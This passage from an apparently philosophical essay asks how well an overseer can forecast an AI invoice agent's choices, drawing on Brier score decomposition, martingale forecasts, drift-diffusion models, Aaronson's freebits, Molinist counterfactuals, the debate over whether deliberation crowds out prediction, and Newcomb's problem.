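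The meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which separates this overseer's honesty from the lack of information:

score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency of the event, so here uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If we group the cases by the forecast they received, resolution is the squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged over all the cases. Calibration error, which Murphy called reliability, is the average squared distance between each case's forecast and the frequency in its group. The table applies these definitions to three overseers who each forecast all 1,000 invoices.

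| Forecast for routine invoices | Forecast for changed details | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The overseer in the last row can tell the invoices apart and names the right option 78 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the overseer in the first row. But its Brier score is slightly worse, because its overconfidence outweighs the benefit of the extra information. An overseer can often correct such forecasts by using past records to replace each stated probability with how often the predicted option was chosen when that probability was given. This correction can't help the overseer who says 0.7 every time, because its forecasts don't distinguish one invoice from another.

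Murphy's uncertainty term depends only on the overall frequency, and a forecaster can score below it, as the second overseer does by a wide margin in this example. Subtracting the resolution from the uncertainty term leaves 0.15, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.6, weighted by the number of invoices of each kind. *Decomposing general scores as simple expectations* calls this remainder "refinement". If 0.9 and 0.4 are the true chances just before the forecast, no forecaster can remove the 0.15. Bröcker shows that the division into resolution and calibration also holds for other strictly proper scores, and for choices among more than two options.

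### How a forecast should move

The chance that an agent will make a given choice changes as it deliberates. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every branch. At first, the walker has a 42 percent chance of reaching the centre by noon. After some bad turns, the chance falls to 26 percent by 11:30, then better luck raises it to 78 percent by 11:45. At 11:49 the walker reaches the centre, and the chance is 100 percent from then on.

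According to Lewis, a later chance is the earlier chance conditional on everything that has happened in between. The present chance therefore equals the average of the possible later chances, weighted by their probabilities. If half of the possible routes bring the walker to a point at 11:30 where the chance is 26 percent, the other half must lead to points where it averages 58 percent, because the two must average to the present 42 percent. A quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The overseer cannot say in advance that the chance will tend to rise or fall, because if there were good reason to expect a higher figure later, the present figure would already be higher. Lewis therefore treats news at 11:00 that the chance will be 26 percent at 11:30 as inadmissible, since it reveals the walker's bad luck in advance.

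An agent's chance of paying can be more likely to rise than to fall, provided the possible fall is larger. For example, a chance of 0.9 may have a 90% probability of rising to 1 and a 10% probability of dropping to 0. The expected change is zero because the drop is nine times as large as the rise but one-ninth as likely.

An overseer's forecasts should behave the same way, so anyone with a record of them can check for mistakes before seeing any outcomes. If forecasts of 0.7 become forecasts of 0.8 on average a minute later, either the earlier ones were too low or the later ones are too high. The size of the changes can also be checked. Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. If a forecast starts at p and ends at 0 or 1, its squared changes should therefore add up to p(1 − p) on average.

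In the four-minute deliberation about the changed bank details, the accountant's forecast probability of payment went from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.7, 0.99 and then 1. The squared changes add up to about 0.21, compared with an expected total of 0.24. One run proves nothing, but if the total averaged 0.5 over many runs from the same starting point, the accountant would be overreacting to passing remarks in the trace.

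### A decision that drifts towards an answer

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff applied to memory judgements in 1978. A running total of evidence, x, starts between 0 and a. It rises at an average rate v, called the drift, while noise of strength s pushes it up and down at random. The agent chooses option A if x reaches a and option B if x reaches 0.

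Let h(x) be the chance of ending at a when the evidence now stands at x. Because this chance is a martingale, its expected change over any short interval must be zero, which gives the equation

v h′(x) + (s²/2) h″(x) = 0.

The first term is the effect of the drift, and the second is the effect of the noise on a curved function. At the edges the outcome is certain, so h(0) = 0 and h(a) = 1. When v is not zero, the only solution is

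h(x) = (1 − exp(−2vx/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2va/s²)).

By the same reasoning, the average time until the decision is (a·h(x) − x)/v. The table uses a = 2, v = 0.5 and s = 1, with times converted from minutes to seconds.

| Evidence x | Chance of ending at option A | Average time left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 49 seconds |
| 1 | 0.73 | 55 seconds |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 36 seconds |
| 1.9 | 0.98 | 8 seconds |

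The evidence drifts upward on average, but the average chance stays the same. From x = 1, where the chance is 0.73, the evidence reaches 1.5 before 0.5 in about 62 percent of runs. A rise to 1.5 adds only 0.17 to the chance, while a fall to 0.5 subtracts 0.27 or a little more. The average chance is then 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.46, which is still 0.73.

An overseer who wants to be surer has to wait, which leaves less time to act. At x = 1 the forecast is only 0.73, but nearly a minute remains on average. If the overseer waits until the chance is 0.95 (at x = 1.72), about 21 seconds remain, and at 0.99 five seconds remain. The chance reaches 1 only at x = 2, the moment the agent chooses, so in this model an overseer who insists on certainty gets no warning.

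Other agents may be easier to predict before they finish deliberating. The drift-diffusion agent stops as soon as it reaches a boundary, but the reasoning models that Scalena and colleagues studied often keep writing long after their answer has become stable. The figures in the table assume that the overseer can see x. An experimenter who records from a brain gets at best a noisy estimate of anything like x, so the forecasts would be even less informative.

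### Chance or missing information?

The formula for the drift-diffusion model is the same whether its noise is real chance or stands for thousands of small causes that nobody has measured. We don't know which is true of human decisions. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) reports that when the philosopher Mark Balaguer asked neuroscientists about the apparent randomness in neurons, Christof Koch replied that no one knows how much of it comes from quantum effects and how much from ordinary molecular jostling.

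The limit on accuracy applies only when the choice is truly random. An overseer who has the invoice agent's random seed can predict its choices with more than 70 percent accuracy, but no one can do so if the agent gets its randomness from atomic decay.

A record of forecasts cannot show by itself whether the remaining uncertainty is due to chance or to the overseer's ignorance. An overseer who says 0.7 for every invoice gets a score of about 0.21 if each payment has a 0.7 chance of happening, but also if 700 of 1,000 payments were certain from the beginning and the other 300 were certain not to happen. A better forecaster would reveal that some of the uncertainty was ignorance, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody has examined the right information. Aaronson therefore puts the burden of proof on a predictor that offers unimpressive forecasts, such as 50/50. To show that nothing better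 was possible, the predictor should explain how the behaviour depended on quantum events, the only events that physics gives us reason to regard as irreducibly probabilistic.

An overseer who estimates a probability from past cases has to decide which cases count, which is known as the reference class problem. For example, an invoice with changed bank details and a confirming email belongs to at least three classes. The agent may have paid 70 percent of all invoices, 40 percent of those with changed bank details, and 8 out of 10 of those with both changed details and a confirming email.

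A narrower class reflects more of what is known about the case but contains fewer examples. If 8 of 10 examples had the same outcome, the underlying probability could still be 0.5 or 0.95. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach sensibly recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but this doesn't specify how reliable the statistics must be, or what to do when two classes of similar size overlap and neither contains the other, such as invoices from old suppliers and invoices sent at the weekend.

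If the choice is chancy, Lewis's view gives the problem a clear aim. There is a chance that belongs to this invoice at this moment, and past frequencies matter only as evidence about it. If the choice is determined, its chance is already 0 or 1, and the different frequencies just correspond to different states of knowledge. With a language model, repeated runs from the same point in the text provide a very narrow class. (For behaviour that appears once in a million runs, even a large class may contain no examples, a difficulty that matters a great deal when testing AI agents.)

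### Could a choice lack a probability altogether?

Aaronson, a computer scientist, asks whether physics might prevent any future technology from forecasting even the probabilities of some human choices. He calls such choices "free" in a technical sense, and calls a system "mechanistic" if an outside predictor can learn its probabilities. Uncertainty about a free choice would be Knightian, a term economists use, after Frank Knight, when no one can reliably put a probability on an event. Someone facing such uncertainty might give the probability that a homeowner will default only as a range, such as 0.1 to 0.3.

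In his definition, a predictor watches a system for some time, receiving a copy of its main inputs, and may interact with it without destroying it. The predictor must then state probabilities for everything the system will do in response to later inputs. It succeeds if these differ from the true probabilities by less than a small amount ε, except with a small probability δ. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the predictor states 0.6 and 0.4, the difference on this measure is 0.1. A class of systems is mechanistic if some predictor can succeed however small ε and δ are, given enough time to watch.

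A radioactive atom counts as mechanistic because physicists can find its chance of decaying as accurately as they like. A digital computer also counts, even if it has a quantum random-number generator, because a predictor can read its memory and emulate it. The invoice agent therefore has a well-defined probability of paying, whichever device supplies its random numbers.

A brain might be different because of the no-cloning theorem, a result in quantum mechanics that no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Aaronson imagines that some quantum states, which he calls freebits, have survived from the beginning of the universe and left no record in anything large enough to measure without disturbing it. A freebit might alter a few molecules near a channel in one neuron, making the neuron fire and eventually tipping a decision. A predictor could not learn the freebit's state in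 advance without disturbing it, and would have no statistical law for calculating its probabilities.

Aaronson says he remains sceptical of this picture, and argues only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it. He discusses several objections, including the Bayesian one that "Knightian uncertainty" is a name for not having finished the analysis, since anyone who has to bet will reveal a probability. He answers that this assumes a rational person must be willing to take one side of every bet, and that even people who do assign probabilities may start from different assumptions, with no guarantee that they will ever agree on one correct figure. This counters the claim that everyone must have a probability, but it does not show that physics contains anything that lacks one.

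Even when a system is chaotic, it may be possible to forecast the probabilities of its outcomes, as with the weather. A butterfly may change whether a storm happens next year, but it hardly changes a forecast of a 23 percent chance, because that figure already averages over countless small disturbances. Aaronson thinks a brain may differ because neurons fire when their input crosses a threshold, so one tiny event could change the probability of a large one. Experiments would have to determine how often and how quickly this happens.

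In the objection Aaronson takes most seriously, an intelligent program runs on an ordinary computer and uses the movements of a gerbil in a box to break ties between equally good options. If the gerbil's movements have no well-defined probabilities, the program's choices have none either. If an ordinary random-number generator replaces the gerbil, the program loses its "freedom", although it reasons exactly as before. It seems absurd that anything important could depend on the gerbil. Aaronson replies that the gerbil is easy to separate from the program, while the noise in a brain may be impossible to separate from its thinking. He admits that this reply is not conclusive, because the details that matter for thought may be far larger than the scale at which quantum states resist copying.

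It is unclear whether the proposal claims that choices have definite probabilities. Its definition compares the predictor's figures with "true" probabilities, which a godlike intelligence could give if it knew the exact physical state. On that reading, the probabilities exist, but no physically possible overseer can find them. The freebit picture goes further, because even the most complete physical description of a freebit leaves its probabilities open. An overseer would face the same practical difficulty either way, but no experiment has yet shown that human choices present it. Aaronson concedes that people are often quite predictable, though he notes that a machine could correctly guess what they will have for dinner and still miss the decisions that change their lives.

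### What would the agent have chosen?

Suppose the accountant halts the agent at minute two, when it has a 0.7 chance of paying, and the company later asks whether it would have paid. If the agent's random numbers came from a seed, the company can find out by resuming the agent with the same seed and inputs. If they came from atomic decay, the agent gets new numbers each time it is resumed and may end differently each time, so it isn't clear that there is a fact about whether it would have paid.

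Theologians argued about the same problem in the 1580s. The Jesuit Luis de Molina wanted to explain how God could govern history while leaving people free, meaning that neither logic nor earlier causes determined what they did. He answered that God knows what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation, and arranges the situations accordingly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* defines this knowledge as covering all true "counterfactuals of creaturely freedom", and places it before God's decision about what to create.

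The Jesuits' favourite example was a story from the first book of Samuel. David is in the town of Keilah and asks God whether Saul will attack it, and whether the townspeople will then hand David over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither happens. The answers therefore seem to describe what Saul and the townspeople would freely have done if David had stayed, since as simple predictions they would have been false.

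Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, asks what could make such a statement true. Saul never attacked Keilah, so there is no actual attack for the statement to match. Nor would his attack follow logically from David's staying. If it followed from David's staying together with other causes, Saul would not have been free in the relevant sense. Saul's intentions and character don't suffice either, because a free person can act out of character or change his mind. They support only the weaker statement that Saul would probably have attacked. Adams points out that a prudent David could act on that probability, but it would not give God the certain knowledge he is supposed to have.

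The Jesuit Francisco Suárez argued that either Saul would have attacked or he would not have, so one of the two statements must be true. Adams answers that denying "he would have attacked" doesn't commit anyone to "he would have refrained", because perhaps Saul might have done either.

Molina held that God's intellect is so perfect that it knows with certainty what is uncertain in itself. Suárez objected that not even a perfect intellect can know more about something than there is to know. He proposed instead that each possible person has the property of being someone who would freely do a certain thing in a certain situation, and that nothing further explains this. Adams finds this proposal hard to refute but says he has no idea what such a property would be. William Lane Craig defends Molina's side in *Hasker on Divine Knowledge* (1992). He argues that statements about what a person would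 freely do are made true by states of affairs that belong to the actual world logically before it is complete.

Alvin Plantinga, who revived Molina's theory, compared possible worlds. On his account, Saul would have attacked if David had stayed, provided that some world in which David stays and Saul attacks is more similar to ours than any in which David stays and Saul does not attack. Adams replies that this only restates the problem. Even if Saul's character counts towards similarity, he could still act out of character, so the comparison does not justify saying that he would definitely attack rather than probably.

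Plantinga also describes a mayor who accepts a bribe of $35,000 and, it seems obvious, would have accepted $36,000. Adams agrees, but thinks this is because the mayor actually took a bribe and a larger offer would not have made that less likely. The halted run contains no actual choice to support a similar inference.

Adams is less comfortable with the case of a butcher who would surely have sold him a pound of beef if he had asked. He suggests that either the butcher's character would have determined the sale, or there was a tiny chance of refusal that we normally ignore. He rejects the view that the butcher's character would have made the sale absolutely certain without determining it.

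Suárez objected to falling back on "probably". He argued that "Saul would probably have attacked" just means that "Saul would have attacked" is probably true, which brings back the statement Adams wants to avoid. Adams instead takes the "probably" sentence to mean that if David had stayed, there would definitely have been facts about Saul that made an attack probable. On this reading, the probability belongs to the attack, and the sentence doesn't require a hidden truth about what Saul would have done.

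Adams's reading fits the invoice agent. At minute two, given its text, its activations and the laws of physics, the chance that it will pay is 0.7. One could follow Suárez and add a further fact about what it would have chosen, but that fact would leave no trace in any of these, so no test could detect it. If Adams is right, the accountant should tell the company that the agent would probably have paid, and no investigation will produce a better answer.

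Over many cases the accountant can say more. If the accountant halts 100 such agents at this point, it is tempting to suppose that about 70 of them were going to pay and the rest were not. On Adams's view no list of the 70 exists, even in principle. But if the accountant had let all 100 continue, there would have been about a 98 percent chance that between 60 and 80 of them paid. The company can use that figure to decide whether halting agents at 0.7 is worth the delay, although it can't learn which of the halts prevented a payment. (Philosophers writing about overseers who wait for a sign before stepping in have built a dilemma on this gap between a sign that makes a choice likely and one that guarantees it.)

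## What should an agent make of predictions of its own choice?

At minute two, the accountant can reasonably give the invoice agent a 0.7 chance of paying. But the agent has to make the choice, and it is hard to see how concluding that it will probably pay could help it decide whether to pay. Some philosophers go further and hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own options while it deliberates. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell separates this claim from her own, which is about how well anyone can predict a free agent.

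### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent's probabilities for its own options should play no part in its decision. Isaac Levi coined the slogan for this idea, "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. On the weak thesis, an agent must treat every option it is choosing between as a serious possibility, so it cannot be certain which one it will take. On the strong thesis, it should not assign any of the options a probability, not even 0.5.

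The main argument for the strong thesis is about betting. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed to measure people's degrees of belief by the bets they accept. If a woman will pay up to $7 for a ticket worth $10 in the event of rain, her credence in rain is 0.7. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains that this method fails for a choice she is making now, because a bet on her own act just adds a reward to the act.

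Suppose an agent is choosing between tea and coffee, and having tea instead of coffee is worth one dollar to her. Left alone, she would almost certainly drink tea. Someone now offers her a bet that pays ten dollars if she drinks coffee. She takes the bet and drinks coffee. The bet gave her a new reason to drink coffee, so her willingness to take it doesn't mean that she expected to drink coffee before the offer.

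Charging for the bet doesn't help. If the ticket costs P dollars, buying it and drinking coffee gains her 10 − P dollars, while refusing it and drinking tea gains her the equivalent of one dollar. She will buy at any price below nine dollars, which suggests a credence of 0.9 in coffee. But if she were instead offered a ticket that pays ten dollars for drinking tea, she would pay anything up to ten dollars, which suggests a credence of 1 in tea. Probabilities for two exclusive options cannot add up to 1.9. The figure for coffee also depends on the size of the prize, and a $1,000 prize would raise it to 0.999.

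Levi also argues that if the price of the ticket for tea measures the agent's credence that she will drink tea, she is certain that she will. By the weak thesis, coffee is then not an option for her. The same would happen whenever one option was better than another, so there would never be a worse option for principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by giving up the agent's credences about what she will choose.

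Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, defends the opposite view. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, he accepts that a bet can change the probability of the event bet on, and concludes only that the link between probabilities and betting rates is looser than it seemed. This is a good reply, because a drink has a temperature even if the thermometer warms it and so gives a false reading. Levi agrees that his argument depends on equating credences with betting rates. He doesn't say that credences about one's options are incoherent if they are separate from betting rates, but he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

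The charge that such predictions are useless can also be made without bets. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines someone who is wondering whether to get up and thinks that she will probably stay in bed. If she took this as a reason to get up, and it convinced her, she would no longer think that she was going to stay in bed, and the reason would be gone. It also makes no sense for her to treat the prediction as a reason to stay in bed, because she can make it false by getting up. White accepts this argument, but only for the choice someone is making now. A prediction about a later choice can still be a reason to act. For example, if you expect to say something cruel to your mother once she is on the phone, that may be a good reason not to call her.

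### The case for having such probabilities

An agent can have probabilities for its own choices even if they don't help it decide. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, points out that people who are deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. They can also compare how likely they are to choose each option. A diner still studying the menu can judge that he is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. Someone torn between job offers from two universities may become more confident of accepting one when the dean adds $10,000 to the salary, even though the decision is still some way off.

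Hájek also objects to the gaps that the thesis would create. The diner might think in the afternoon that there is a 50 percent chance he will order red. According to the thesis, this credence should vanish when he starts to deliberate and a new one should appear when he finishes, although no evidence justifies either change. The gaps would also spread to credences about other events. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and knows that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. He could not have a credence that she will worry, because it would equal his credence that he will choose Iraq.

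In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 percent confident before lunch that the butler did it. She learned something relevant at lunch and is still working out what it implies. Reporting her credence as 75 percent would be misleading, and she does not have a new one yet. Her opinion on whether the butler will strike again is suspended as well.

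One could insist that the old figure remains her credence until she replaces it. Liu and Price think much of the dispute consists of choices like this about how to use words. James Joyce, a prominent critic of the thesis, describes an agent's growing intention to act as a kind of belief, and in that usage a deliberating agent plainly has beliefs about what it will do. Ramsey and Levi keep intentions separate from beliefs. But Joyce also holds that a rational agent may, while deliberating, ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price think this was always the important part of the crowding-out thesis. They compare it to being asked whether you believe it is raining, which you answer by considering the weather rather than by studying your own mind. Similarly, an agent that asks itself whether it will pay looks for reasons to pay.

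They are right that the two sides agree about more than they seem to. But the claim that agents may ignore evidence about themselves is substantive, and it matters most when the evidence is discouraging. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* considers someone who wants to run a marathon but has kept only 30 percent of her past exercise resolutions. It compares her with a runner who always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30 percent chance of getting a place in the race, because places are assigned by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on each of them running. Vavova argues that the first runner would be mistaken to think about her chances as the second does, because keeping up the training is up to her and winning the lottery is not.

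Vavova does not conclude that the first runner should ignore her record. A smoker who forgets how often people fail to quit may try to quit alone in a stressful month, when it would have been better to arrange some support. Vavova thinks deliberation "complicates" prediction but does not rule it out, and she sketches two ways to make this precise. The runner might be more confident of success than the objective chance warrants, or she might treat her record as weaker evidence than the odds of a lottery.

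The first suggestion violates Lewis's Principal Principle, as Vavova acknowledges, and it is hard to defend. The other people with such records could also have kept their resolutions, but 70 percent of the time they didn't. If they all raised their credence to 50 percent because success was up to them, the bookmaker would make money from them as a group. The second suggestion is more promising, since a person may know of a change in her life that makes her record a poor guide.

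### Certain, but still undecided

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, thinks that predicting and deciding answer different questions, but rejects the idea that they belong to two separate standpoints. A tennis player who asks whether she will lose looks for evidence, such as her opponent's form, while one who asks whether to lose looks for reasons to throw the match. Evidence never adds up to a decision, but a decision can take it into account. For example, the player may throw the match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength.

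Hieronymi also denies that an agent must be uncertain about a choice in order to make it, which contradicts even Levi's weak thesis. Suppose your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement so completely that you are confident of it too. You still haven't made up your mind, because you don't yet see the reasons as she says you will. As you come to see them that way, your trust in her prediction grows. Deliberating still has a point unless you believe that the outcome does not depend on it. Someone with a genetic condition that has a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal, whatever she does, is uncertain of the outcome but has nothing to decide.

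The invoice agent could be like the person with the perceptive friend. Suppose the accountant has tested a copy of the agent and found that it pays even when told it will, and then tells the agent that it will pay. The agent can believe the message, but it still has to find the email and check the sender, because these steps lead it to pay.

Predictions become awkward when agents expect to choose badly. In a familiar example, Professor Procrastinate knows that if he agrees to write a review, he will never finish it. Hieronymi thinks he should decline, because merely resolving to do better would be unfair to everyone waiting for the review. But people can also use such predictions as excuses. Hieronymi discusses White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. He tells a friend's secret now to impress a popular crowd, because he would have let it slip eventually anyway. White's rule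 is that people may not use their expected failings to gain benefits they would have to forgo if they were better. Under this rule, Pierre may tell the secret now if he does it only to prevent a more damaging disclosure later.

An overseer can forecast an agent's choice whatever the agent believes about it. Hájek notes that the crowding-out thesis applies only to the person deliberating, so the bookmaker can set odds on the runner while she makes up her mind. These arguments therefore don't undermine the accountant's probability of 0.7.

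### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle in which an agent knows that someone has predicted its choice but is not told the prediction. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both.

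| | The predictor expected one box | The predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of rational choice disagree about this case. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that is the best evidence that you will get what you want, while causal decision theory recommends the act that does most to bring it about (Ahmed 2019, *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*).

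Let p be the predictor's accuracy, whichever choice you make. On the evidential theory, the expected values are

one box: 1,000,000p

both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p).

Taking one box is worth more than taking both when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or p is above 0.5005. At 50.05 percent, both options are worth $500,500. At 90 percent, the figure Huttegger (2023) uses in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, one box is worth $900,000 and both are worth $101,000. An acquaintance who guesses slightly better than a coin toss would therefore be accurate enough. The threshold is low because the visible prize is small. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would need to be more than 75 percent accurate.

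A causal decision theorist accepts that people who take one box usually find the million, but still recommends taking both because your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. If r is your credence that this box is full, then in causal decision theory taking one box is worth $1,000,000r and taking both is worth $1,000,000r + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of r. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to be rich would always tell you to take both.

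Levi thinks that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He describes the predictor's reliability as the probability that you will take one box, given that it predicted one box. To work out how likely the million is, given your choice, you then need a probability for each prediction. Together with the reliability, these imply a probability for each of your options, which the crowding-out thesis rules out. We can avoid this by instead describing the reliability as the share of people who take one box and find the million, say 90 percent of those who take one box. This figure takes your choice as given, so you don't need a view on how likely that choice is.

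### When an agent's forecast of itself affects its choice

Some evidential decision theorists have tried to show that their theory also recommends taking both boxes if the agent thinks carefully enough. Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger if and only if the predictor has filled the box. Once you know whether you feel it, you learn nothing more about the money from your choice, so you might as well take the extra $1,000.

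Ellery Eells argued that reflective agents always have something like a tickle. Whatever allowed the predictor to foresee a rational agent's choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already has the information its choice would have provided. Huttegger calls Eells and Richard Jeffrey, who made a similar argument, "somewhat cavalier" about how the agent acquires this knowledge. Brian Skyrms examined that process step by step and found that it can go wrong.

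In Skyrms's model, the agent has a probability x that it will end up taking both boxes. This probability is evidence about what the predictor did, so it affects how valuable each option looks. The agent then becomes more inclined towards the option that looks better, which changes x, and the process repeats.

Let d be the agent's probability that the box holds the million if the agent takes one box, minus its probability that the box holds the million if the agent takes both. Taking one box then looks better by 1,000,000d − 1,000 dollars, which is positive when d is greater than 0.001. Skyrms adopts Eells's idea by assuming that d shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain that it will take one box, or certain that it will take both.

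Suppose d = 3.2x(1 − x). An undecided agent, with x = 0.5, then has d = 0.8, which matches a predictor that is 90 percent accurate. Taking one box looks much better, so x falls until d reaches 0.001, at an x of about 0.0003. Below that point, taking both boxes looks better and x rises again. The agent therefore settles at a 99.97 percent inclination towards one box, and in Skyrms's phrase it is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It ends up certain of taking both boxes only if x started above about 0.9997. So reflection does not reliably lead an evidential agent to the causal theorist's choice.

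It makes more sense to think of x as the strength of an inclination during an unfinished calculation than as a forecast. A good forecast has no foreseeable drift, but an agent that understood Skyrms's rule would know from the start that x would fall from 0.5 to almost zero. This distinction supports Liu and Price's suspicion that people on different sides of the crowding-out debate use "credence" to mean different things.

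Eells replied with a model in which agents feel an increasing urgency to decide and so avoid getting stuck. Huttegger objects that this adds a new element to evidential decision theory instead of showing what the theory itself implies. He instead changes Skyrms's assumption that the agent stops when the two options look equally good, even though its choice would still be evidence about the box. Huttegger sees no reason to stop there, because the agent could still learn more about its own attitudes. In his model, d keeps shrinking as the agent reflects, whatever the value of x.

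If d starts at 0.8 and halves at every step, it is 0.0016 after nine steps, and taking one box still looks better. After ten steps d is below 0.001, so taking both boxes looks better, and x rises until the agent is certain to take both. An overseer who read the agent's leanings halfway through would have seen it heading confidently towards taking only one box.

Huttegger presents this as a limited reconciliation, which fails for agents that expect not to be fully effective. It also doesn't get the agents more money. A good predictor forecasts where the deliberation will end, not the agent's early leaning, so it leaves the box empty for an agent that will eventually decide to take both. Huttegger describes a version in which the agent finishes deliberating certain that the box is empty.

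### What if the agent tosses a coin?

An agent might hope to escape the problem by tossing a fair coin to decide. No predictor without inadmissible evidence can then be more than 50 percent accurate. That is just below the threshold, so the evidential argument for taking one box no longer applies.

An agent can do better with a biased device, depending on how the predictor responds to it. Suppose the agent uses a decaying atom to take one box with probability 0.51 and both with probability 0.49. The predictor knows these chances but not how the atom will behave.

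| What the predictor does | The agent's average winnings |
|---|---|
| Fills the box, because one box is more likely | $1,000,490 |
| Fills the box with probability 0.51 | $510,490 |
| Leaves the box empty, because the agent is randomising | $490 |

In the first row, the agent does better than someone who always takes one box, because the predictor treats a slight tendency as a settled choice. In the second row, the agent does best by taking one box with probability 1. Nozick adopted the rule in the third row to close the loophole, so the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise.

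The agent also has to follow the device's result. Suppose the result, based on the atom's behaviour, is to take one box. A causal decision theorist will notice that taking both boxes would still add $1,000, and will take both unless something prevents it. A predictor who foresees this will treat the agent as an ordinary two-boxer, whatever device it carries.

### Did the two-boxers have a chance to be rich?

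One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causal decision theorists reply that most two-boxers never had the opportunity to get rich, because they faced an empty box, while most one-boxers faced a full one. Ahmed calls this the opportunity defence, and he tests it by turning a well-known thought experiment about free will into a Newcomb problem.

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, an overseer called Black will step in before Jones chooses if a sign shows that Jones is about to make a choice Black doesn't want. Jones makes the choice Black wants by himself, so Black never needs to step in. This makes Black a counterfactual intervener, an overseer who would have stepped in if the sign had been different. Ahmed builds his argument from four cases.

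1. Jones votes by pressing M for McCain or O for Obama. A chip in his brain watches for a pattern that always appears in the few seconds before he decides to press M, and sometimes appears when he doesn't. If it appears, Black makes him choose Obama. It never does, and Jones presses O. Many philosophers would say that he had no opportunity to vote for McCain.
2. The chip watches for the pattern, but Black can't do anything about it. Jones now has the opportunity to vote for McCain.
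3. If the pattern appears, Black leaves Jones alone but reprograms the voting machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can press M, as in case 2, but he can't record a vote for McCain, any more than in case 1.
4. The machine pays money instead of recording votes. Pressing O pays $1,000 and pressing M pays nothing. If the pattern appears, Black reprograms the machine to pay an extra $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this. The pattern doesn't appear, he presses O, and he gets $1,000.

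Case 4 has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. Pressing M corresponds to taking one box, and pressing O to taking both. Everyone who presses M gets the million, because the pattern always appears before they press it. Pressing M therefore has the higher evidential value as long as the pattern appears in fewer than 99.9 percent of runs where people press O. But pressing O pays $1,000 more whatever Black has detected, so it is the better choice under the causal theory.

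Ahmed then argues that Jones had the opportunity to press M, because nobody was stopping him. But Jones had no opportunity to press M without getting $1,000,000, because Black had arranged to prevent that, just as he prevented a vote for McCain. Ahmed concludes that Jones had the opportunity to get $1,000,000, so he can't excuse getting only $1,000 by saying he had no such opportunity.

Ahmed argues that even if Jones could not have pressed M when he pressed O, because the pattern was missing, he could have waited and pressed M later. He adds that the argument works even if the pattern is only very likely to come before M. If Black locks Jones in a room with a combination lock that has 100 million settings, Jones might hit on the right one, but nobody would seriously say that he has an opportunity to leave.

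The most important objection is about what "opportunity" means. A causal decision theorist holds the past fixed. When Jones pressed O, the pattern had not appeared and Black had not touched the machine. If Jones had pressed M instead, he would have got nothing, so in this sense he had no opportunity to make a million. Ahmed accepts this but applies the same test to case 1, where the pattern had also not appeared and Black was not intervening. If Jones had pressed M there, he would have voted for McCain. Anyone who uses this sense of opportunity to defend two-boxers must therefore admit that Black left Jones an alternative.

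The opportunity defence survives this argument, but its supporters must reject the usual description of Frankfurt's case. If the pattern always comes before M, nobody has ever pressed M and received nothing, yet the two-boxer must also say that this would have happened. But in Ahmed's sense of opportunity, Jones had a chance that he could not have used by moving his finger differently at that moment.

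Part of the disagreement is about when to ask the question. In case 4 the pattern can appear only a few seconds before the choice, while Jones is deliberating. Whether he would get the million was still unsettled earlier in his deliberation, but it was settled by the time he reached for the button. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor may have filled or emptied the box years before, so the agent can't point to any moment in its deliberation when the money was still undecided. The two-boxer's excuse therefore seems better in the usual version than in Ahmed's.

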